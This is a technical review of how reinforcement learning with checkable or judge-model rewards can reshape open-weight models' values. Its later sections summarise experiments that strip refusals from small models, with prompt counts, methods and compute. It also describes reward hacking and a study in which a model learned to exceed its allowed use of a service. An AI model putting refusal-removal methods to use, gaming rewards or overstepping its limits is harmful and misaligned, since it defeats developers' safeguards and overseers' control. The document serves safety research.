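# Verifiable-reward reinforcement learning and the cost of reshaping open-weight models' values

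## How models are retrained and what a checkable reward is

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. Its parameters are the numbers, set by training, that turn a prompt into a reply. Before release, developers usually train such a model to decline dangerous requests and to answer helpfully and honestly. This training works by changing the parameters, so anyone who downloads them can weaken or replace its effects with further training. How far a developer can rely on training as a safeguard therefore depends on who could afford to change the model's values after release.

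The cost of retraining a model's values may depend on the training method, because different methods need different inputs. Teaching by example requires written answers. Teaching by preference requires people to compare answers, and usually a second model fitted to their choices. Since 2024, developers have also made heavy use of rewards computed by a short program, which require neither written answers nor comparisons. If such a program could replace the people, it would remove one of the main costs of retraining a model's values. It isn't obvious that it could, because nobody has a program that can check honesty the way one can check a sum.

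### What open weights allow

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It defines a model as open-weight if the public can download its parameters, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Most models called "open source" come with neither the data nor the code. A developer can release a closed model's parameters later, but can't undo the release.

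*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. After outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the old one. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy can switch off any filter that came with it, change the weights and share the altered version without the developer's knowledge. Casper and colleagues concede that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make that training onerous. The useful measure of a safeguard is therefore how much it costs to remove.

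### Learning from written answers and from preferences

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), somebody collects prompts and supplies the answer that the model should give to each. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training nudges the parameters until the tokens of the supplied answer become more probable. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all tokens of the reference answer, of

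log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

SFT is cheap to run and fairly easy to get working, but it treats one reference answer as the only right one. It also needs a source of reference answers, though some purposes require only a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which training on fewer than 100 examples reversed protections that developers had designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

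Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's comparisons of different answers. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first wrote answers for an SFT stage of about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, between four and nine at a time; a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. PPO also trains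 a value model, usually about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected score, and the update depends on whether an answer scored better or worse than that estimate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant that takes less compute because it keeps the preference labels but drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the same goal reduces to a simple classification loss on pairs of answers. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the probabilities the original model gave them. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented project that retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 models, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO with a reward model took about 28 hours on two.

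Preference labels no longer have to come from people either. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company labeled each pair by having an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the two answers four times and averaging the results. Preference data has therefore become cheaper for reasons unrelated to checkable rewards, so a comparison with InstructGPT's 40 contractors would overstate how much checkable rewards save today.

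### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3*. The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive reward if the answer passes a check and zero if it doesn't. Each prompt comes with a checker, and *Tulu 3* used 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test, using a small verification function for each type of constraint. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), RLVR has the advantage of needing neither human preference pairs nor a stage for training a reward model.

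The original recipe doesn't quite fit that description. *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with PPO, which needs a value model, and got its best results by starting that value model from a general reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. It draws several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score. People often mention GRPO and RLVR together, but GRPO is a method for turning scores into weight changes, while RLVR is a choice about where the scores come from. They can be used separately, and *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a learned reward model.

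DeepSeek-R1's precursor, R1-Zero, combined the two without an SFT stage. Its share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek-AI concluded that the method depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power rather than large-scale human annotation.

### One update, worked through

Suppose someone wants a model to be brief and rewards replies under 50 words. Length rewards are a standard type, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them alongside rewards for accuracy and format. The trainer gives the model one prompt, such as "Why is the sky blue?", and samples four answers. A program counts the words in each answer.

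| Answer | Words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 74 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 120 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 210 | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column comes from the rule

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures spread, is about 0.43. The update then makes every token of answer A somewhat more probable in its context and every token of B, C and D somewhat less probable. A single update can gain only a limited amount from changing any one token's probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage only compares an answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Answer D gets no extra penalty for being longer than B.

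After many such rounds over many prompts, perhaps two answers in four are short, and the advantages become +1 and −1. Once all four are short, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model stops learning from that prompt. It also learns nothing if it never produces a short reply, because all four rewards are then zero. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that already appears occasionally in the samples, whereas SFT can push a model towards an answer it would almost never have written.

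Nobody had to write a short answer in this example, and the checker is one line of code. But the training took more computing, because the model had to write four answers for each update. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, and R1-Zero drew 16. The checker is also easy to exploit, since an empty reply has fewer than 50 words and would earn full marks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score well that its trainers didn't intend.

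### Limiting the drift, and training fewer weights

Most recipes subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original, averaged over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The rarer a trait is in the original model, the larger the divergence needed to make it common. In the example above, raising the share of short replies from one in four to nine in ten requires a divergence of at least 0.95. If the original had given short replies only once in a thousand times, reaching nine in ten would require at least 5.9.

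In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) writes RLHF, DPO and RLVR as ways of maximising the same quantity, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Whoever runs the training picks β and can leave the penalty out, including someone who wants to change a model's values. Krishnamurthy's small-scale example is nanochat, an open-source project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, which includes a simplified GRPO stage on school mathematics with no KL penalty.

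Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost of the training step and works with any of these methods. It freezes the model's large tables of weights and, for each one, trains two thin tables and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than one per cent as many. This greatly reduces the memory that training needs beyond the model itself. The machine still has to hold the whole model, and in reinforcement learning it still has to generate every answer for scoring.

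### Rewards from a rule and rewards from another model

The word "verifiable" covers two arrangements that differ a lot in what they can reward. A rule-checked reward comes from a fixed program. No person or model judges the answer at the time of scoring, so anyone who runs the same check on the same answer should get the same score. The two main examples in DeepSeek-R1's training were a program that compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler that ran the model's code against prepared tests.

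A model-judged reward comes from another AI model that reads the answer and marks it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions that have no single checkable answer. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, and a judge model decides which of them the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for one such scheme. For example, a medical rubric might give weight 3 to naming the likely cause, weight 1 to saying when to see a doctor, and weight −2 to recommending an unproven remedy. An answer that names the cause, doesn't say when to see a doctor and doesn't recommend the remedy earns 3 + 0 + 2 out of a possible 6, or 0.83, which GRPO then uses as the reward. DeepSeek-R1's developers instead trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled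 safe or unsafe, and used its scores in the last phase of R1's training.

A language model assigns the marks in a rubric, even though the yes-or-no format and the formula can make it look like a rule. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes rubric methods as replacing the binary verifier with a language model as judge. Some papers use the term "verifiable rewards" for model-judged rewards too. *HarmRLVR* (2025) has the term in its title, but its reward is a rating by another language model, Qwen3-8B.

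A judge model can score anything its user can describe in words, which a fixed program can't, and a small one is free to download. So if reward-based training has made values cheaper to change, the reason may be cheap AI judges more than checkable answers. But judges are less reliable. DeepSeek-AI reports that when the reward comes from a model instead of predefined rules, the model being trained becomes more likely to find shortcuts as training goes on. The team used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

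### Which values can a fixed rule express?

A fixed program can measure surface features of a text, such as its length, its format, the share of its words in a given language, whether it contains certain phrases, and whether its last line matches a stored answer. Some values show up in features like these. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a rule about refusals to train models to be safer. Each training prompt was labeled harmful or benign, and a program compared the model's answer with a list of stock refusal phrases. The model earned a reward for refusing a harmful prompt and lost points for refusing a benign one. The models improved substantially in fewer than 200 training steps.

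A rule can therefore encode a value, at least in part. The program recognises the wording of a refusal but cannot detect whether any other answer is dangerous, useless or wrong. Whoever labelled the prompts had already made the moral judgement. Zhang and colleagues also needed a learned reward model to keep the answers to benign prompts helpful.

Honesty is much harder to check. The InstructGPT team noted that measuring it would mean comparing what a model outputs with what it "believes", and settled for testing whether its statements were true. They also stoped asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, because the contractors had to guess too much about how somebody would use it. On the simpler question of which answer was better, the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. A short program seems unlikely to settle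 questions on which trained people disagree. Krishnamurthy similarly rules out RLVR for subjective tasks such as creative writing and conversational manners.

In principle, a rule can still reward a trait indirectly, by rewarding an outcome that the trait helps produce. A model that earns points for good deals in a bargaining game might become a tougher negotiator, even though the program only adds up the points. Whether it would also be tougher outside the game is an empirical question.

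### Aims, barriers and actors

"Changing a model's values" covers three aims that need separate evidence. Refusal removal means altering a model so that it complies with requests it learned to decline. The knowledge is already in the weights, and the trainer only has to change the response. Adding a dangerous capability means making the model able to do something it couldn't do before, even when it didn't refuse. Changing a disposition means altering a tendency that appears across many situations, such as a tendency to deceive users, even those who asked for nothing harmful. A model that has lost its refusals can still be honest with its users.

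These aims also respond differently to the same intervention. Casper and colleagues, reviewing attempts to filter training data, find that leaving out material on whole fields of science can create durable limits on capability, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusal does not. Reinforcement learning may also have uneven effects. *DeepSeekMath* found that it made the model's most common answer correct more often, but didn't raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. The authors took this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, so it's weak evidence about dangerous skills, but it suggests that refusals would be easier to change than new capabilities would be to add.

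The barriers to retraining are computing, data and skill. Researchers usually measure computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. RLVR needs no written answers, but it uses more processor time because the model has to generate many attempts. Avoiding written answers may help little with refusal removal, since SFT needs so few examples for it. Both methods also need little computing for harmful retraining, which *Token Buncher* (2025) puts at under two GPU-hours with either one. Skill is the hardest barrier to measure. *Tulu 3* says that many subtle implementation details can disrupt a reinforcement learning run, and someone also has to design a reward that the model won't exploit. Published code does much of the engineering but far less of the reward design.

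Tse and colleagues sort the people who might do this into four tiers. Ordinary users don't modify weights. The other three tiers correspond roughly to a hobbyist who works alone with LoRA and public tools on a single, often rented, machine; a small skilled team that can retrain all of a model's weights and build the systems around it; and a funded organisation with money, computing and private data on the scale of a developer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a harmless study of prompt classifiers, gives an idea of a hobbyist's budget. It used 109 GPU-hours on rented consumer graphics cards, including pilots and follow-ups, which cost $88.60.

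Model size limits who can retrain a model. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a twentieth of them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk posed by the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. But they add that a capable team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without training anything.

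## When theory says a checkable reward will move a model's values

Training with a checkable reward makes some of the answers a model already gives more common and others rarer. How far it can move a value therefore depends mostly on how often the model already shows the relevant behaviour and how closely that behaviour correlates with the reward. The mathematics implies that rewarding correct sums may leave a model's safety almost unchanged, but that the same algorithm with a different check may change it more.

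### How often a group of answers carries a signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers to a prompt earn the reward, and the trainer draws G answers independently. The chance of a uniform group, as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. That leaves a chance of

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

that the group contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers.

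Suppose a model's answers are sampled in groups of eight, and a program rewards exactly those that show some behaviour. If 1 per cent of answers show it, all eight lack it with probability 0.99^8, or about 92 per cent, and the chance that all eight show it is negligible, so only about 8 per cent of groups carry a signal. If 20 per cent of answers show it, all eight lack it with probability 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent, so about 83 per cent of groups carry a signal.

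The size of the update also varies among mixed groups. For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update on one prompt is a direction, from the unrewarded answers towards the rewarded ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers are rewarded. With eight answers, this factor is 0.33 when one is rewarded and 0.5 at an even split. A rare rewarded answer that appears once in a group therefore gets two-thirds of the maximum factor, but it seldom appears. The last column below averages the factor over all groups, counting uniform ones as zero.

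| Answers showing the behaviour | Groups of eight with a signal | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.003 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.026 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.46 |

Refusals are probably towards the easier end of this table. Cho and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent of the prompts in their largest safety test before any retraining. If every prompt drew harmful answers at that rate, 70 per cent of groups of eight would be mixed. The real share would be lower, because some prompts nearly always draw a refusal and others nearly never do. A disposition such as deceiving a user who asked for nothing harmful may be far rarer. If it appears in one answer in a thousand, the model can learn about it from fewer than one group in a hundred.

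If a model never shows a behaviour, rewarding that behaviour has no effect, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the only training signal left is the KL penalty, if the trainer uses one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible answer some positive probability. "Never" therefore means too rarely to appear in the samples the trainer draws.

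Their experiments suggest that RLVR seldom reaches far into that rare region. They compared six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after RLVR, with thousands of attempts at most questions. At most 2 per cent of the questions a retrained model solved were ones the original had not, and every model lost the ability to solve more questions than it gained. RLVR did improve reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, one model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 12 to 96 per cent, although the original could also solve all of them within 2,048 attempts. With another starting model and a single dataset, SFT kept or widened the range of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. These results all concern reasoning tasks, so applying them to dispositions is an inference, but the sampling problem is the same.

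A trainer can work around a behaviour being rare at the start of training. For a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of answers, drawing 64 answers instead of eight raises the share of mixed groups from 8 to 47 per cent, but generating them takes eight times as much compute. Judge models have an advantage over yes-or-no rules here, because a graded score can rank eight answers even if none of them fully shows the behaviour. Guidance can also help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that raising a success rate from zero to any positive value makes a mixed group possible. A short round of SFT could raise the rate, but somebody would have to supply the written answers that RLVR was supposed to make unnecessary.

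If a rewarded behaviour is rare at the start of training, that may also only delay its spread. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a learner with three possible actions, where training pushes on each action in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability. When two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. In another simulation, cheating always earned the reward and honest work earned it 80 per cent of the time. A learner that rarely cheated at the start learned to work honestly, but with enough further training it shifted to cheating. Geodesic warns that these simulations don't prove anything about language models.

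### From a reward to a change in safety

A reward also moves behaviours that it doesn't target, if they tend to occur in the same answers. Cho and colleagues derive how much this changes a model's safety. They treat each answer as following one of a finite number of "token paths", or patterns of generation. Path r has a fixed chance g(r) of succeeding at the task and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe, and the original model follows it with probability p(r). Training maximises average success minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. For any candidate distribution q over the paths, that quantity equals

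β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*), where q*(r) = p(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities q*(r) add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible choice is q = q*. In other words, the ideal trained model is the original with every path reweighted by w = exp(g/β). Successful paths gain, and they gain more when the penalty β is small.

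The average safety of this ideal model is the original model's mean of s × w, divided by its mean of w. A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, so subtracting the original safety gives

change in safety = covariance(s, w) / mean(w).

Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof establishes this equality, which also gives its direction. Safety falls if successful answers tend to be less safe. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

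To see the sizes involved, let β be 0.5 and let half of the original model's answers earn the reward. A rewarded answer then has weight e², or about 7.39, an unrewarded one has weight 1, and the mean weight is 4.19. Suppose that 40 per cent of rewarded answers and 60 per cent of unrewarded answers are safe, so that overall safety is 50 per cent. The mean of safety times weight is

0.5 × 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.78.

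Subtracting 0.5 × 4.19 leaves a covariance of about −0.32, and dividing by 4.19 gives −0.076, so safety falls from 50 to about 42 per cent. Calculating the change directly gives the same answer, because training raises the share of rewarded answers from 50 to 88 per cent, and 40 per cent of those are still safe. If half of the rewarded answers and half of the unrewarded ones had been safe, safety would have stayed at 50 per cent.

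*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this ideal version of RLVR as a filter that changes how many answers pass the check but not the mix of answers among those that pass. As β approaches zero, the trained model becomes the original model restricted to passing answers. In the worked case, safety would then fall to 40 per cent and no further.

Cho and colleagues trained with β at 0.0001 and 0.001. At such values the ideal model would discard practically every failing answer, so the penalty offers almost no protection and the theorem's reassurance depends on the independence assumption. For cases without independence, they give a worst-case bound equal to the square root of the chi-squared divergence (the original model's average of (q*/p − 1)²). In the worked case, this bound allows a change of 76 percentage points when the true change is under 8. With yes-or-no rewards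 and β near zero, the bound drops below 100 points only if more than half of the original model's answers already passed the check.

### The test on mathematics and code models

The theorem also treats each prompt separately. If a harmful request never appears in training, no answer to it earns a reward, so the ideal model gives each answer with the same probability as before. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on arithmetic could change how a model responds to a request for a weapon, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

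Cho and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after training. Six were trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, and two with SFT on mathematics. The researchers tested them on 1,418 prompts: 178 on hate speech, 40 on polarising subjects such as immigration, 100 on physical safety, 100 harmful questions, and 1,000 from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests. One automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (safest) to 4, and another classed it as harmful or not. The brackets below give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

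| Training | Change in harm score | Change in share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| SFT | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | +24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) |

Results varied between models around these averages. On BeaverTails, the share of harmful answers rose by between 0.6 and 5.8 points in four of the six RLVR models. The largest rise, from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, was in the 32-billion-parameter model. The share fell in the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answered 63 per cent of these prompts harmfully before RLVR. Most of the six models therefore seem roughly unchanged rather than safer.

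The comparison with SFT rests on two models, OpenThinker and s1.1, both built from the same 32-billion-parameter original. Their scores on the 2024 AIME rose from the original's 13.3 per cent to 60.0 and 53.3, while RLVR raised it only to 16.7. Part of the gap in safety may therefore reflect how much each model changed rather than the training method. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because one 7-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on a standard mathematics test through RLVR, while its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose by only 2 points.

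*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that safety always holds up so well. After GRPO on 5,000 general prompts with no safety reward, the Qwen3-4B base model was 13.2 points less safe than after GRPO with safety prompts mixed in. The gap was 1.4 points for a version that had learned safety in an earlier stage of training. These results suggest that the robustness of a model's safety depends on how the model learned it, but they compare two training mixtures rather than the model before and after training, so they don't show that the base model lost 13 points.

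### When the reward is tied to harm

Getting a sum right plausibly has little to do with giving dangerous advice, as the independence assumption requires. Cho and colleagues assume independence for "well-designed" rewards and acknowledge that it can fail for poorly crafted ones. But anyone who downloads a model can choose a reward that is not independent of safety. The same formula then predicts how much damage that choice can do.

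| Original model | Safety before | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward independent of safety | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of rewarded and 60% of unrewarded answers safe | 50% | 42% | 40% |
| Reward goes only to unsafe answers, 1% of the total | 99% | 93% | 0.4% |

The last row is the ideal endpoint, but training would still start slowly because mixed groups are scarce. The trainer also needs a check that correlates with the harm, though it doesn't have to detect the harm itself.

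Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with an innocent reward. They derive a covariance law for each single training step, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that one can score from the text of an answer,

change in the trait = covariance(trait, new probability / old probability).

This version doesn't assume that training ever reaches an ideal model. However, the new probabilities are known only after the step, so the equation can account for changes but not predict them.

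They tested it with GRPO on a model of half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice sums with four options, and each prompt included a suggestion from another person. The reward depended only on the right answer. When the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, the trained model had no tendency to follow them. When they were right half of the time, one training run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. At 75 and 90 per cent, two runs in three did. The covariance estimate came within 0.016 of the measured change on average. Training with a reward that only checked arithmetic had therefore made some of these models defer to other people's suggestions, which is a disposition of a sort, although a narrow one in a very small model.

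Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, deliberately set reward against good conduct. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B completed jobs by calling an outside service. The instructions limited its use of the service, but exceeding the limit earned more reward. After training on the task reward alone, violations that earned more reward rose from 12.5 to 70.8 per cent of attempts. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained the conflict, the rate still reached 97.9 per cent after 128 updates. Violations also appeared on tasks where Shen had observed none beforehand. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each run that broke a rule reduced the rewarded violations to zero in the same test, so the outcome depended on what the scoring program counted, not on the use of a program for scoring.

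Shared parameters can push a trait further than the filter predicts. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. When each accepted mistake was specific to a single problem, training cut that share to 2.5 per cent, because the same string was penalised on the other 63 problems. When the checker accepted the same mistake everywhere, the share averaged 16 per cent after training, but runs varied so much that it may not have risen at all. At the next higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points, in all ten runs. When every problem had its own parameters, the result no longer depended on how widely the checker accepted the mistake. If this carries over to language models, which is very uncertain, a check that rewards the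 same trait on nearly every prompt would spread it more effectively than the simple theory suggests.

### Randomness as a ceiling on the update

If a model's answers to a prompt hardly vary, even a reward designed to do harm has little to compare. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, turn this into a bound on the gradient, the set of parameter changes that raises the training objective fastest. Its length is at most

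C × √H,

where H is the entropy of the model's answers, averaged over prompts. Entropy measures randomness and is zero if the model always gives the same answer. The constant C grows with the largest possible reward, with the strength of the KL penalty and with how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The proof works through the probability that two independently drawn answers differ, which is never larger than the entropy. It assumes that the model is still close to the original, so it describes the early part of training.

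As the entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the reward. But a model can answer very randomly and still learn nothing if the variation has no connection with the reward. The bound can also be loose. For a model with only two possible answers, reducing the probability of the rewarded one from 20 to 1 per cent lowers √H by a factor of three but the gradient with respect to the model's output scores by a factor of sixteen. Adam, the optimiser that most of these experiments use, rescales gradients before applying them, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce an equally small change in the weights.

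Feng and colleagues built a defence on this result. Their first attempt reduced the randomness of a model's answers on one collection of harmful prompts, but the model still gave some varied answers to other harmful prompts, which reinforcement learning could amplify. The bound also doesn't restrict SFT, whose gradient on the output scores is largest when the model assigns the supplied answer a low probability, which is when reinforcement learning has the least to learn from.

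## Experiments that remove refusals by supervised training and by reinforcement learning

In theory, refusals should be among the easiest values for reinforcement learning to change. Researchers have now tried this on more than a dozen small open-weight models, and it worked on all of them with few prompts or little computing. The evidence that reinforcement learning works better than supervised fine-tuning is weaker. None of the three main studies used a reward that a fixed program could compute, so they are better evidence about cheap AI judges than about checkable answers.

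Most of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in a way classed as harmful under the test's criteria. Those criteria differ between tests, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### Sixty-four prompts without answers

*HarmRLVR*, an October 2025 study from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared training methods on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were Llama chat models from Meta, two were Qwen models from Alibaba, and one was a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning. The researchers took 64 harmful prompts, covering 16 categories of harm, from an existing safety benchmark.

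The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with only the prompts supplied, and another model rated how harmful each answer was. The SFT runs used answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whose refusals had already been removed. The DPO runs used the same answers as the preferred half of each pair and a refusal as the rejected half.

They then tested the retrained models on 820 other harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The original Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 97 per cent, SFT to 84 and DPO to 42. The DPO model often repeated the harmful request instead of answering it. Across all five models, the rate averaged 96 per cent after reinforcement learning and 85 after SFT.

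Reinforcement learning also needed very little data. On Llama 3, ten prompts gave a rate of 89 per cent, higher than SFT achieved with 64 prompts and answers, and 314 prompts gave 98 per cent. Reinforcement learning didn't need the answers, but this saved little effort, because the researchers had generated them with a model that anyone can download.

The 13-point gap between the methods on Llama 3 also depends on counting only the top rating. The average rating was 4.81 out of 5 after SFT and 4.96 after reinforcement learning, so both models were close to the maximum. The SFT models often kept a disclaimer or avoided a direct answer, which may be why fewer of their answers got the top rating. SFT results also varied with training length. In the tuning runs in the paper's appendix, the best SFT version of Llama 3 reached 81 per cent and then fell to 66 with further training, while its score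 in the main results is 84 per cent. The researchers chose when to stop training using scores from the same evaluation, which inflates the scores of both methods.

Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers, was the hardest to change. Drawing four times as many answers per prompt raised its attack success rate from 84 to 94 per cent but barely raised Llama 3's, which fits the sampling theory.

The researchers also checked whether the models could still do ordinary work. The table gives average accuracy on three tests: judging whether film reviews are positive, sorting news by topic, and solving school mathematics problems.

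| Model | Original | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 67% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88% | 89% | 89% |

SFT seriously damaged the two Llama chat models but not the other three. Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama 3.1's score by six points, so the abstract's phrase "preserving general capabilities" fairly describes its effect on four of the five models.

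### The same computing for both methods

Feng and colleagues ran a more careful comparison as groundwork for their TokenBuncher defence. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral's Ministral 8B on prompts from BeaverTails. Both methods used roughly equal computing, running on the same two graphics processors for similar lengths of time, always under an hour. Reinforcement learning used 4,000 prompts, with rewards from a small classifier trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. SFT used more data, 15,000 prompts together with the answers that BeaverTails pairs with them.

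SFT depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Feng and colleagues therefore ran it at low, medium and high learning rates. They measured harmfulness partly with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests, and mathematical ability with GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

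| Training | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 70% |
| SFT, small steps | 30% | 88% | 71% |
| SFT, medium steps | 66% | 33% | 61% |
| SFT, large steps | 68% | 49% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79% | 89% | 72% |

SFT with small steps preserved the model's mathematical ability but left most refusals in place. Larger steps removed more refusals but damaged that ability. Reinforcement learning removed the most refusals and caused no damage that these tests could detect. On HarmBench, a broader set of 400 harmful requests, the two methods were much closer: 44 per cent after SFT with large steps and 45 per cent after reinforcement learning.

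The trade-off probably arises because SFT trains the model to imitate text it didn't write. The model learns to comply, but it also picks up that text's length, style and mistakes, and larger steps increase this effect. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it does little to change the features those answers share. *HarmRLVR* reports measurements that support this. On ordinary prompts, the KL divergence from the original Llama 3 was 0.13 after SFT and 0.02 after reinforcement learning. On harmful prompts, it was 0.18 and 0.03. These are presumably averages per token, since raising compliance from 2 to 97 per cent requires a divergence of about 3.8 per answer.

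Feng and colleagues' results for Ministral don't support their claim that the trade-off is strict. SFT with small steps raised harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 20 to 69 per cent, while the GSM8K score rose from 73 to 74 and the MATH score fell from 52 to 49. Reinforcement learning still did better, with 84 per cent harmful answers and no loss on either mathematics test. But someone with a copy of Ministral could have used SFT to remove most of its refusals with little loss in mathematics.

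Training a small add-on with LoRA worked about as well as training all the weights. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning with LoRA produced 78 per cent harmful answers and kept the GSM8K score at 88, while the two SFT runs with LoRA produced 64 and 66 per cent and cut the score to 50 and 35.

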